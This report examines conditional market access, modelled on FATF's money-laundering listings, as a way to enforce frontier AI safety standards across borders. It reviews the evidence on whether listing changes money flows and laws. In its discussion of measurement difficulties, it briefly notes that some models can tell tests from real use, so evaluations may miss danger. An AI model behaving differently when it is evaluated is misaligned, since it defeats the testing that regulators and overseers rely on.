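# Market access as a way to enforce frontier AI safety standards

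## What conditional market access is and why it is proposed for AI

Conditional market access is a way to enforce a standard across borders. A government or group of governments lets a foreign country or firm sell, buy or raise money in its market only if that country or firm meets the standard. Governments already use this method against money laundering and unsafe airlines. Since 2023, several researchers and the head of at least one AI company have proposed versions of it for frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which could pose serious risks to public safety.

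### Why one country's rules are not enough

A firm can train a model in one country and sell access to it over the internet in most others. The harms can cross borders as easily. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone could release an AI-designed biological or chemical agent far from where they designed it, that AI-enabled propaganda and phishing can target people in any country, and that thieves can copy a model exactly because it is a set of digital files. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that national regulation may therefore fail to protect even the country that adopts it.

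Regulation also puts the country that goes first at a disadvantage. Testing can delay releases and compliance takes staff and money, while a developer in another country may face neither burden. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already cite national competitiveness, and expect that pressure to grow as the technology advances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that feel this pressure even though they favour stronger safeguards, because they fear losing an advantage to others that move faster. Governments could end up in a race to the bottom, weakening their rules to help their own firms.

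Political scientists call this a collective-action problem. Every country would be better off if all of them regulated, yet each does better by leaving the cost to the others. In an invented example with two countries, regulating costs a country 2 units of income and reduces expected harm by 1.5 units in each country. If both regulate, each pays 2 and avoids 3 units of harm, so each ends up 1 unit better off than if neither had. If only one regulates, it pays 2 and avoids 1.5, which leaves it 0.5 worse off, while the other avoids 1.5 and pays nothing. Each country does better by not regulating, whatever the other does, so neither regulates and both miss the gain they could have had.

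Within a country, the state solves problems like this by punishing those who shirk, but no world authority can do the same for AI. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) judged the technology too multifaceted, the actors too varied and the geopolitics too complicated for any single global body, and expected overlapping institutions instead. The United Nations' work since then fits that forecast. The General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts in 2025, but UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel's work informs a Global Dialogue in which member states discuss how to manage AI, but neither can punish a state that refuses to act.

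Restricting market access can supply some of the missing punishment. In the example above, suppose that other large markets took 1 unit of trade away from any country without rules. Each country would then be half a unit better off regulating, whatever the other did.

Denying market access also hurts the country that does it, because its importers lose suppliers and its exporters lose customers. Each member of the enforcing coalition, the group of states that deny access, would prefer the others to bear these losses. Trager and colleagues propose writing the denial into the standard, so that a country would keep its own good standing only if its law barred the relevant trade with countries that were not in good standing. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to use political capital to change the international rules. They concede that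 this stronger agreement would be harder to launch. The exit of one key market could also lead others to leave, which could weaken or end the agreement.

### What a coalition can withhold

A coalition can refuse products from countries that fail its safety standard. Trager and colleagues propose a broad version that covers goods "whose supply chains embody AI", which could include ordinary manufactured products as well as chatbots. The threat matters most to countries that hope to export AI or things made with it. Border controls are harder to enforce on software than on physical goods, because users can download a model or query one on a server abroad. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development.

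States can also refuse to supply inputs, mainly compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. Compute suits this purpose better than algorithms or data because it is physical, and a chip held by one developer is unavailable to others. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring states without a certified system of frontier AI regulation from importing advanced chips. Chips for Peace, a framework published by the legal research institute LawAI, relies on the same threat. It compares the power to deny chips and data centres to non-complying states with the control of highly enriched uranium that underlies nuclear agreements. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes existing export controls as already working through conditional access and suggests tying the condition to safety.

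Raising a country's cost of finance doesn't require a government to stop shipments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes lists of countries whose controls it finds weak. In response, banks and investors may ask for more checks, charge more or avoid those countries. When no government has ordered them to do this, the pressure is market enforcement.

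Advocates of AI enforcement often cite FATF as a precedent. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) says FATF's standards were never voluntary in practice, because non-compliance "meant blacklisting in the financial markets". The more detailed AI proposals adopt FATF's method of judging countries but rely on trade controls instead of banks for enforcement. Banks already have legal reasons to worry about money laundering in their own business, but lenders so far have no comparable reason to charge a country more because its AI regulator is weak.

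### Judging a firm or judging a country

A coalition must also decide whom the standard applies to. It can apply the standard to individual firms, as the Forest Stewardship Council does for timber. Independent certifiers audit forestry companies and their projects, and buyers who want responsibly harvested wood can look for the certificate. A well-run company can earn it even if its country's forest laws are poor.

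In aviation, an airline's market access can depend on how well its government oversees the country's airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration examines whether a foreign government's oversight meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. If the oversight falls short, the agency can prohibit all of that country's airlines from operating in the United States, including those that are careful about safety.

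The proposal from Trager and colleagues follows the aviation pattern. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries' oversight of AI, an approach known as jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would inspect each country's regulator, which would in turn inspect the firms. This arrangement is partly meant to protect secrets. To check a frontier developer properly, an inspector may need to see how it builds its models, and a government with leading firms will not want an international body, with staff from rival states, to learn that.

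Another reason to apply conditions to countries is that conditions on firms protect a market from bad products but don't reach developers that never sell there. A lax country can host such developers, and their models can still do harm abroad. Only that country's government can stop them. The drawback of conditions on countries is that a developer with excellent safety practices loses its customers if its regulator is weak, as a careful airline does.

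### What the standard might require

Proposals for a frontier AI safety standard share many requirements. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives one of the more concrete lists. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer that would be subject to the standard. Models above a threshold of training compute would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block the release of a model that failed. Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

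Before any of this, a developer has to decide which dangers to test for and how much risk is too much. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers this risk assessment. According to the summary of its safety chapter in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a developer that signs the code must keep a documented framework for identifying and reducing systemic risks, set criteria for acceptable risk, review the framework every 12 months and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

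Current rules differ between jurisdictions and are partly voluntary. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks and standards so fragmented that firms were unsure which to follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but risk management was still "largely voluntary", with a small number of legal regimes starting to make some practices mandatory. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If a coalition had made such arrangements a condition of market access that summer, most of the 24 countries would not have met it, possibly including some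 of the coalition's own members.

AI safety is also hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. An airline inspector knows roughly what a sound maintenance record looks like, but an AI inspector might certify a country whose developers ran every required test and still released a dangerous model.

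### How it compares with the alternatives

The best-known alternative is treaty inspection, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield would give an "IAEA for AI" the same three tasks he attributes to the agency, which are setting nuclear safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and access. The IAEA does not punish violations itself but can refer them to the UN Security Council, a process that Trager and colleagues call contentious and slow. A more obvious obstacle for AI is that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members of the Council and can each veto action against themselves.

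A treaty could bypass the Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China jointly lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, with each government free to verify compliance by its own means. This would reach the countries that matter most, but the two rivals would have to agree at the start. A group of willing states could begin conditional market access without them. Inspection and market access can also work together, since inspectors find breaches and the loss of trade makes them costly. Belfield's own plan combines the two through an international agency that certifies countries and a chip agreement that penalises those without a certificate.

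Voluntary commitments are quick to make and need no treaty. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies agreed on safeguards with the Biden administration, and at the G7 summit in June 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. Brookings objects that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard".

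General economic sanctions and conditional market access both impose economic costs on a country, but they differ in what the country must do to end them. A government may impose sanctions for a war, a coup or a weapons programme, restrict trade that has little to do with the offence, and lift the sanctions when the politics change. Under conditional market access, a government states the standard in advance, restricts trade connected with it, and restores access once the country complies.

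In practice, it can be hard to separate conditional access from geopolitical exclusion. Existing export control regimes deny technology to countries that fail their requirements, and Trager and colleagues observe that these requirements are often geopolitical. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei urged the G7 leaders to cooperate on a trade in chips and critical components "that excludes China". If China could not join by adopting the safety rules, the exclusion would give it no reason to adopt them. In his essay, Amodei proposes a more open coalition that would eventually admit countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", though those standards cover the rejection of AI-powered repression as well as safety.

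*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* offers an explanation of why trade might succeed where other kinds of pressure fail. Countries exchange benefits in trade agreements, so a member that breaks its promise risks losing what it received in return. Human rights treaties involve no comparable exchange, and states rely on reporting, monitoring and complaints to enforce them. Safety rules for AI are in a similar position, because a country that neglects them loses no benefit that another country was providing. Conditional access adds such a benefit by making entry to another country's market depend on following the rules.

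The statistical evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly than advocates suggest. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and meta-analysed the 82 stronger ones. The exceptions it found were trade and finance agreements and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a trade component makes an agreement much more likely to work. But governments sign trade agreements because they want the trade, so the success of those agreements is weak evidence that a safety agreement with a trade penalty attached would work. The result on enforcement mechanisms is more relevant, but it does not show that trade is the mechanism to use.

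### Four tests

Whether conditional access would work for frontier AI depends first on whether it changes behaviour. A government that wants its access back can pass the required law and open an office to administer it, but never apply the law. Such paper compliance would leave the models as dangerous as before.

Evasion is another problem. Traders can route chips through a third country, and developers can rent computing power abroad. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and their makers cannot recall them after release.

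A third test is who bears the burden. A listing or an export ban affects everyone in the country, including firms that did nothing wrong. A poor country may also lack the engineers and money to build the regulator that the standard requires.

The last question is who has the right to impose it. Two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026), so the states that could withhold the most are also home to developers that pose much of the risk. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei's essay, objects that governance of dangers on the scale he describes "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". It calls for a UN verification process in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber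 risk would have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards.

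## How FATF listing puts pressure on a country

The G7 set up FATF at its 1989 Paris summit, mainly to tackle drug money. A year later FATF issued 40 Recommendations on how a country should keep criminals out of its financial system, and after the September 2001 attacks it took on terrorist financing as well. The Recommendations are not a treaty, and no court can enforce them. FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions belong to its wider network, most through regional bodies that apply the same standard.

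FATF's first blacklist, in 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories as non-cooperative, and FATF had removed them all by 2006. FATF says its current review process began in 2007. It strengthened the process in 2009 and adapted it in 2015 to a new style of evaluation, which tests both whether a country's rules exist and whether they work.

### What the evaluators grade

Under the Recommendations, a country should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, require banks to identify their customers and keep records, and run an office that receives reports of suspicious transactions. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries grade the country's technical compliance with each of the 40 Recommendations, meaning whether it has the required laws and institutions in place. There are four grades, from compliant to non-compliant.

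The experts grade effectiveness separately, from high to low, on 11 outcomes. A country might get full marks for a law that requires banks to report suspicious transactions but a low mark for the related outcome, because banks send few reports and prosecutors never open them.

FATF's members meet in a Plenary each February, June and October. Under the procedures for the current round (FATF, 2024), work on an evaluation starts at least 18 months before the Plenary that discusses it. Experts visit the country, and then the country and outside reviewers comment on the experts' drafts. The Plenary spends three to four hours on each report and can order changes only by consensus, so a government that wants its grades changed has to persuade all the members.

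### From a poor report to a public list

A poor report sends the country to FATF's International Co-operation Review Group. The October 2024 text of the procedures sets four thresholds, and a country needs to meet only one of them:

- It is partially compliant or non-compliant with 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
- It has one of those two grades on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the money laundering offence, the terrorist financing offence, the freezing of terrorist assets, customer checks, record keeping and suspicious transaction reports.
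- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low.
- Its effectiveness is low on six or more outcomes.

The last two thresholds don't measure legislation, so a country with flawless laws can still come under review. FATF also reviews countries that join neither it nor a regional body, and countries that block publication of their evaluation. Any delegation can also nominate a country for review based on direct and specific knowledge.

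FATF then gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money, roughly the cash and bank deposits in the economy. The rest wait in a pool from which FATF can select them at any time. Since 2024, it has treated the least developed countries more leniently.

Several of these rules are new to the fifth round of evaluations, which began in 2024. In the fourth round, a country needed 20 poor grades for referral on technical compliance, and the size threshold was $5 billion. FATF now intends to evaluate each country every six years, whereas earlier rounds took about a decade (AML Intelligence). Evaluators put more weight on results, and each report comes with a list of priority actions. Countries have three years to deal with their deficiencies before they automatically face further measures (FATF 2022). FATF amended the procedures again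 in June 2026. The Plenary adopted the round's first two reports in October 2025, so there has been little time for any country to be listed under the stricter thresholds.

After referral, a country normally has a 12-month observation period to fix its problems in private. If it fully or largely completes every priority action, the review ends without a public listing. If it doesn't, a regional group of reviewers draws up an action plan with deadlines, and FATF asks for a commitment from senior government officials. A country that gives the commitment goes on the grey list.

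The blacklist is for countries that refuse the commitment or fail to act on it. FATF first calls on its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and the sources of their money. If the country still makes no progress, FATF can call for countermeasures. For North Korea, these include ending correspondent relationships with its banks and closing their foreign branches.

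FATF has discretion over when to escalate, and it often waits. In June 2026, it noted that every deadline had expired for Cameroon, grey-listed since 2023, and Haiti, grey-listed since 2021, but it encouraged both to continue (FATF, 2026). It was firmer with Vietnam in October. FATF will consider next steps if Vietnam makes no tangible improvement by the next Plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

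FATF's blacklist has three countries on it. North Korea and Iran face countermeasures, and Myanmar faces enhanced due diligence. The grey list had 22 entries in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), issued in June. FATF removed four in October and added none, which leaves Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Larger economies have also been on the grey list, including South Africa and Nigeria, which left in October 2025, according to Legality Simplified's *FATF Updates List of High-Risk and Monitored Jurisdictions* (2025).

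Going by the dates in FATF's statements, the four countries that joined the grey list in 2026 did so 17 to 20 months after their evaluations were adopted. Of the four countries that left the list in October 2026, Côte d'Ivoire had been on it for two years, Monaco for two years and four months, Bulgaria for three years, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four years.

To leave the list, a country must complete its action plan and then host a team of at least five reviewers. The team normally spends two days meeting ministers, officials and private firms to check that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. If the reviewers are satisfied, the next Plenary can remove the country from the list. If the members can't agree, the country's status doesn't change.

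### Monaco, 2022 to 2026

Moneyval, the regional body for European countries outside FATF, adopted its evaluation of Monaco in December 2022. Monaco did not make enough progress during its observation period, and in June 2024 it made its political commitment and FATF put it on the grey list. The European Commission added Monaco to the EU's list of high-risk countries a year later.

FATF's action plan for Monaco called on it to understand its exposure to the proceeds of tax fraud committed abroad, to ask other countries more often to find and seize criminal assets, and to punish firms that broke the rules. Monaco also had to finish staffing its financial intelligence unit, put more resources into its investigating judges and prosecutors, and seize more suspect property. Little of this involved passing laws, and a government can't satisfy such a plan without a record of requests, penalties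 and seizures.

In June 2026 FATF judged Monaco's plan substantially complete and approved a visit. On 30 October it took Monaco off the grey list, three years and ten months after the evaluation. Brodie's (2026) headline gave the local view: *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*. On 7 December the European Commission announced that it was dropping Monaco from the EU's list too.

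Monaco was an easy case in some respects because it is rich, has few institutions to reform, and has an economy that depends on attracting other people's money. Haiti's government, by contrast, has had an action plan for more than five years amid a security crisis that FATF acknowledges.

### Why a grey listing hurts

FATF says that its public warnings put pressure on countries to reform "in order to maintain their position in the global economy". But in its June 2026 statement, it asks governments only to take its findings on grey-listed countries into account when they assess risk. It explicitly does not call for enhanced due diligence on these countries, and it says that its standards "do not envisage derisking", the practice of dropping whole countries or classes of customer to avoid cost and legal risk.

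Suppose an importer in Nairobi owes a supplier in Ohio $40,000. The importer's bank has no direct access to the US payment system, so it keeps a dollar account with a larger bank in New York, its correspondent. The Kenyan bank takes the money from the importer and instructs the New York bank to pay. The New York bank then debits the Kenyan bank's account and passes the dollars to the supplier's bank.

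Before it processes the payment, the New York bank compares the names with sanctions lists, and its software scores the payment for risk, partly by country. The bank has never met the importer, so it relies on the Kenyan bank to have checked its own customer, and on Kenya's supervisors to have checked the Kenyan bank. Kenya has been on the grey list since February 2024, and its action plan includes better supervision of financial institutions and more reports of suspicious transactions. FATF has therefore publicly found fault with the checks the New York bank relies on.

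The bank may respond by raising Kenya's risk score. The software then stops more payments, and an analyst has to ask for the invoice or find out who owns the importing company for each one. The legal risk rises too. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that after the October 2026 Plenary, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American institutions to consider FATF's stance on listed countries when they review their policies. If a payment later turns out to be laundered money, an investigator can ask what the bank changed after that notice.

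This can end the relationship. Suppose the New York bank handles 10,000 payments from the Kenyan bank and earns $20 on each, or $200,000 a year.

| Yearly cost to the New York bank | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged payments, at $100 each | $10,000 (1% flagged) | $60,000 (6% flagged) |
| Annual check on the Kenyan bank | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of a $50 million fine | $25,000 (1 in 2,000 chance) | $50,000 (1 in 1,000 chance) |
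| Profit or loss on $200,000 of income | $115,000 profit | $10,000 loss |

The account now loses money even if all 10,000 payments are legitimate. The New York bank could raise its fee to $25 and make $40,000 a year, but its managers may not think that is worth any chance of a $50 million fine, which they can eliminate by closing the account. If they close it, the Kenyan bank has to find another correspondent or route its dollars through a third bank, which adds a fee and a delay. The importer then pays more for the same machine parts, and other Kenyan firms that buy abroad also pay more.

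In some places the law adds to the pressure. EU banks must apply extra checks to transactions involving countries on the European Commission's high-risk list, and the Commission considers FATF's grey list when drawing it up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026). The United Kingdom also used to require enhanced due diligence for grey-listed countries. Since 30 June 2026, that duty has applied automatically only to countries on the blacklist, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). British banks must still apply closer checks wherever they assess the risk as high, and they can consider a country's record in that assessment. A grey-listed country could therefore still face slow payments through London.

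### Morse's theory of market enforcement

The fullest account of this process is *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021) by the political scientist Julia Morse, who calls it unofficial market enforcement. In her theory, FATF's list works because it gives banks and investors information that bears on their profits. Examining the money laundering controls of every country where they do business would be expensive, so they use the list as a guide to risk. Some move their business elsewhere and others charge more for staying. Banks and firms in the listed country lose money and press their government to comply, which gives officials who had little interest in financial crime an economic reason to act.

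A FATF listing puts market pressure on a country only if banks and investors trust FATF's assessments. If FATF listed countries for their politics, banks would learn nothing from a listing about the risk of handling those countries' money, and would lose nothing by ignoring it. FATF's published thresholds and its reviews by experts from many countries help make the list credible, although some governments dispute that it applies its rules evenly.

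For a listing to put pressure on a country, the country must also compete for capital, meaning that its government wants foreign banks and investors and they can go elsewhere. Monaco fits that description closely. North Korea doesn't, because sanctions had already cut it off from most of the business that a listing could threaten. Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016. Sanctions had already removed much of what it stood to lose, but its leaders also have political objections to the treaties on terrorist financing and organised crime that FATF wants it to apply in full.

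The word "unofficial" describes American banks' response to a listing better than European banks' response. EU law requires a Frankfurt bank to run extra checks on a Kenyan payment, so the bank makes a market decision only when it goes further and raises its fees or closes the account. The pressure from listing therefore comes from both legal duties and commercial caution, and it is hard to tell how much would remain if governments withdrew the duties.

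### What finance supplies

FATF bears little of the cost of enforcement because banks pay for it through their compliance departments. Banks would need these departments anyway, since the law requires them to screen customers and counterparties and lets regulators fine them for failures. Those laws largely follow FATF's Recommendations. Recommendation 13, for instance, requires a bank to examine a foreign bank's controls before opening a correspondent account for it. A country that complies with FATF's standard therefore equips its own banks to put pressure on countries that don't.

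Under a trade ban, each government is tempted to leave enforcement to its allies, but the New York bank in the example needs no persuading because closing the account saves it money. The Kenyan bank can't easily avoid the pressure by switching to another bank, since most dollar payments pass through a limited number of large banks that answer to American regulators.

A list of countries with weak AI oversight would work as FATF's does only if governments first gave some industry a legal duty to check how its customers' countries oversee AI, and penalized firms that ignored what they found.

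## What FATF listing has achieved

A FATF listing could cost a country money, make its government change its laws, or reduce crime. Any of these effects could occur without the others, though advocates of FATF's method often claim all three without distinguishing them. A government that expects to lose money may pass a law before it loses any, and criminals may carry on as before once the law is in force.

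There is strong evidence that listing leads countries to change their laws. Listing probably also reduces the money coming into a country, at least for a while, but researchers disagree about how much. Nobody has shown that listing reduces money laundering.

### Does a listing reduce money flows?

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that capital inflows, the money that foreigners lend to a country or invest in it, fell steeply around the time of a listing. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) applied related methods to newer data and found a smaller drop.

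Other studies looked more closely at banks. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) counted payments sent over SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) tested her theory of market enforcement and found that international banks lent less to listed countries. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) repeated her test with more countries, and the effect disappeared. Kudrle (2009) and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) also found little or no effect.

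| Study | Countries | Years | Measure | Change with listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens | 2000–2007 | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Balakina and co-authors | 126, of which 29 listed | 2000–2015 | Yearly growth in cross-border bank claims | No consistent effect |
| Collin and colleagues | All those on SWIFT | 2004–2014 | Monthly number of customer payments | 7–10% fewer received, no consistent change in number sent |
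| Morse | 49, of which 10 listed | 2010–2015 | Lending by international banks | Down about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 135, of which 47 listed | 2010–2015 | Same as Morse | No significant change |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 | 2000–2017 | All capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 listed | 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

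The last two results are shares of a quarter's GDP, so they look larger than they would as shares of annual GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate means that inflows fall by $760 million in a quarter, and Lagarda and Verastegui's means a fall of $130 million to $260 million. In annual terms, they put the fall in each kind of inflow at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 percent of GDP.

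Both pairs of economists had to separate the effect of a listing from everything else that moves money across borders, such as US interest rates, oil prices and a country's credit rating. Lagarda and Verastegui's basic model looks like this:

inflow = country effect + quarter effect + δ × listing + other influences + error

The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, and the quarter effect removes anything that hit all countries at once, such as a global recession. "Listing" equals 1 in the quarters close to a listing and 0 otherwise, so δ is the average change in inflows in those quarters.

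Dozens of variables could count as "other influences". Including them all makes the estimate unreliable, but if researchers choose a few by hand, their choice can shape the result. Both studies therefore used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to the prediction. Lagarda and Verastegui ran it twice, once to find what predicts inflows and once to find what predicts listing, and kept every variable selected in either run.

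Kida and Paetzold found that every kind of inflow fell. Foreign direct investment, such as a company building a factory abroad, fell by 3.0 percent of quarterly GDP, and purchases of shares and bonds fell by 2.9 percent. Total inflows dropped sharply when FATF published the listing and then recovered. Kida and Paetzold suggest that investors overreact at first because they don't know how local firms or other investors will cope. They also checked whether the money had moved to informal channels, but the unexplained part of countries' balance of payments rose too little to account for most of the fall.

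In a second test, Lagarda and Verastegui compared each country with itself just before and just after the quarter in which FATF published its listing. FATF sets its meeting dates in advance, and a country can't choose the quarter in which it joins the list, so a sudden drop in that quarter is better evidence of the listing's effect than a slow decline over the surrounding years. Bank inflows dropped by 1.25 percent of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43 percent. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because many banks' compliance software changes a country's risk category only when FATF issues its official statement.

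The paper also checks whether something else caused the drop. Oil prices, US bond yields and a common measure of market fear did not jump in the same quarters. When the listings were randomly reassigned to other FATF statement dates 500 times, the actual falls in inflows lay outside the middle 99 percent of the results, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But the data are quarterly, so the test can't separate the effect of a listing from that of a credit downgrade or political crisis in the same country a few weeks earlier. The results for money leaving the country are less reliable. For bank outflows when a listing is published, one table shows a fall and another shows a rise, neither statistically significant.

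The SWIFT study has the advantage of monthly data on actual payments. Collin and colleagues also quote figures that show why a bank might pull back from serving foreign banks. One British bank said that maintaining an account for a foreign bank typically cost no more than £2,400, and that enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000.

Two of their other results fit the theory less well. Declines were more likely in payments from other countries with weak controls than in payments from countries with strict supervision, where they had expected the largest falls because banks there have the most to fear from regulators. They also found only limited evidence that trade or other flows changed. The first result may partly reflect the data, since a payment can pass through several countries and the records don't show where it started. Even so, it fits poorly with a theory in which cautious banks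 in New York and London do most of the enforcing.

Morse's estimate has faced the most direct challenge, from Case-Ruchala and Nance. Her dataset had 3,288 observations, each covering one country in one quarter. Her model dropped any observation that lacked a control variable, such as inflation or government debt. Only 656 observations remained, and the number of listed countries fell from 47 to 10. Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the control variables but kept the same small sample, and lending still fell after a listing. When they ran the same comparison on all 47 listed countries, the estimated fall shrank to between 2 and 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. They also tested purchases of foreign shares and bonds, which investors can sell quickly, and again found no effect.

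This shows that Morse's 15 percent depends on ten countries that may not be typical. It is weaker evidence for the claim that listing has no effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance warn against treating their simple comparisons as proof of causation. A later version of the test used a method better suited to countries listed at different dates. Its plausible range for the effect on bank lending ran from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, which includes both zero and Morse's estimate.

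Lagarda and Verastegui's data partly reconcile the two sides. Without control variables, they also found no significant effect on inflows, and the effect became clear only after they added controls, starting with US interest rates. They take this as a sign that simpler studies missed the effect. But US interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the quarter effect in their model should already have removed them. It is unclear why adding them changed the estimate, so the figure of 1.3 to 2.6 percent may depend on modelling choices more than its precision suggests.

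### Why the estimates differ

FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions also deter investors. For example, a corruption scandal that brings down a country's largest bank could both drive out foreign money and lead to poor grades from FATF's evaluators. A researcher who sees inflows fall around the listing could then blame FATF for losses the scandal caused. Control variables help only if they capture the scandal, and a credit rating might reflect it late or not at all.

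Timing creates the opposite error, because a study that compares only the months on either side of a listing's publication misses whatever banks did earlier. Banks can react early because the evaluation report is usually public before FATF publishes the listing. Kida and Paetzold found that money began to leave a few quarters before a listing, which is consistent with local investors knowing more about their country than foreigners do. Lagarda and Verastegui measured a fall in bank inflows of 1.55 percent of quarterly GDP when they dated the event from the first public announcement, compared with 1.25 percent otherwise.

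The studies also measure different things. Morse and her critics looked at the total that international banks had lent, while Kida and Paetzold looked at new money arriving each quarter. Suppose a country owes foreign banks $20 billion and normally receives another $500 million a quarter. If new lending stops for two quarters and then resumes, inflows fall to zero for those quarters, but the total is only $1 billion, or about 5 percent, lower than it would have been, and normal fluctuations could hide that. A sharp but temporary fall in inflows could therefore produce both Kida and Paetzold's large estimate and Case-Ruchala and Nance's null result.

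The studies disagree partly because they count different lists. Kudrle's data run from 2000 to 2007, when FATF used its first blacklist and had not yet created the current grey list. Banks also had less to fear in those years. According to Collin and colleagues, fines by US regulators for money laundering and related failures peaked at $15 billion in 2014, with more than half of that from a single sanctions case. Balakina and her co-authors combined several versions of the list and used yearly data, which would make a fall that lasted only a few months harder to detect.

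Grey listing has probably reduced payments and investment from abroad since 2010, but by less than the highest estimate suggests. Lagarda and Verastegui built on Kida and Paetzold's method and estimated a fall in capital inflows about a third as large. Even that smaller fall would matter to a finance minister, and losses are heavier than average in developing countries and recovery after delisting is slow. But the effect is not large or consistent enough for every study to find it, as we would expect it to be if banks abandoned every listed country.

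### Does it change laws?

Morse's evidence on laws is much stronger than the evidence on money. She studied whether countries had made financing terrorism a crime under a law that met FATF's standard. About 20 countries had such a law in 2009, and more than 100 had one about six years later. Many governments had passed laws soon after the September 2001 attacks, but these often had large gaps. The rapid increase in laws that met the standard came after FATF began issuing its current lists in February 2010.

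In a talk at UCLA's Burkle Center, Morse compared countries that FATF listed with those it didn't. In 2009, about 20 percent of the countries FATF never listed had a strong law, while none of those it later listed did. Almost all listed countries adopted one within five years of being listed. An unlisted country had only about a 25 percent chance of doing so over the same length of time. Overall, listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer to adopt one than many poorer countries that it did list.

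A gap this large is hard to explain by chance, or by the listed countries already being keener to reform, since they had started further behind. But besides any pressure from banks and investors, a listing ties the country's exit from the list to an action plan, embarrasses the government in public, and often brings technical help from abroad. Morse's comparison shows that listing works as a whole, but not how much of the result comes from that pressure.

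Morse argues that markets contributed, citing individual cases and the fact that the countries that complied fastest were those where cross-border banking mattered most. In the Philippines, lending by international banks changed little when FATF first grey-listed the country, but fell sharply after the country had been on the list for some time and FATF threatened to move it to a more serious category. The firms that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad then lobbied for reform because transfers had become more expensive. Turkey is a less clear case. Lending fell there too, but FATF also threatened to suspend Turkey's membership, and the government could have changed its law to avoid that humiliation even if no bank had reacted.

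Case-Ruchala and Nance agree that FATF has been very influential, but they doubt that financial losses explain it. They suggest that officials may still believe in a financial effect that has faded or never existed, and that FATF's lists are one noisy signal among many. Drawing on other scholars, they add that FATF may have persuaded officials that money laundering is a serious problem, offered them ready-made solutions, or used peer pressure to shame them into action.

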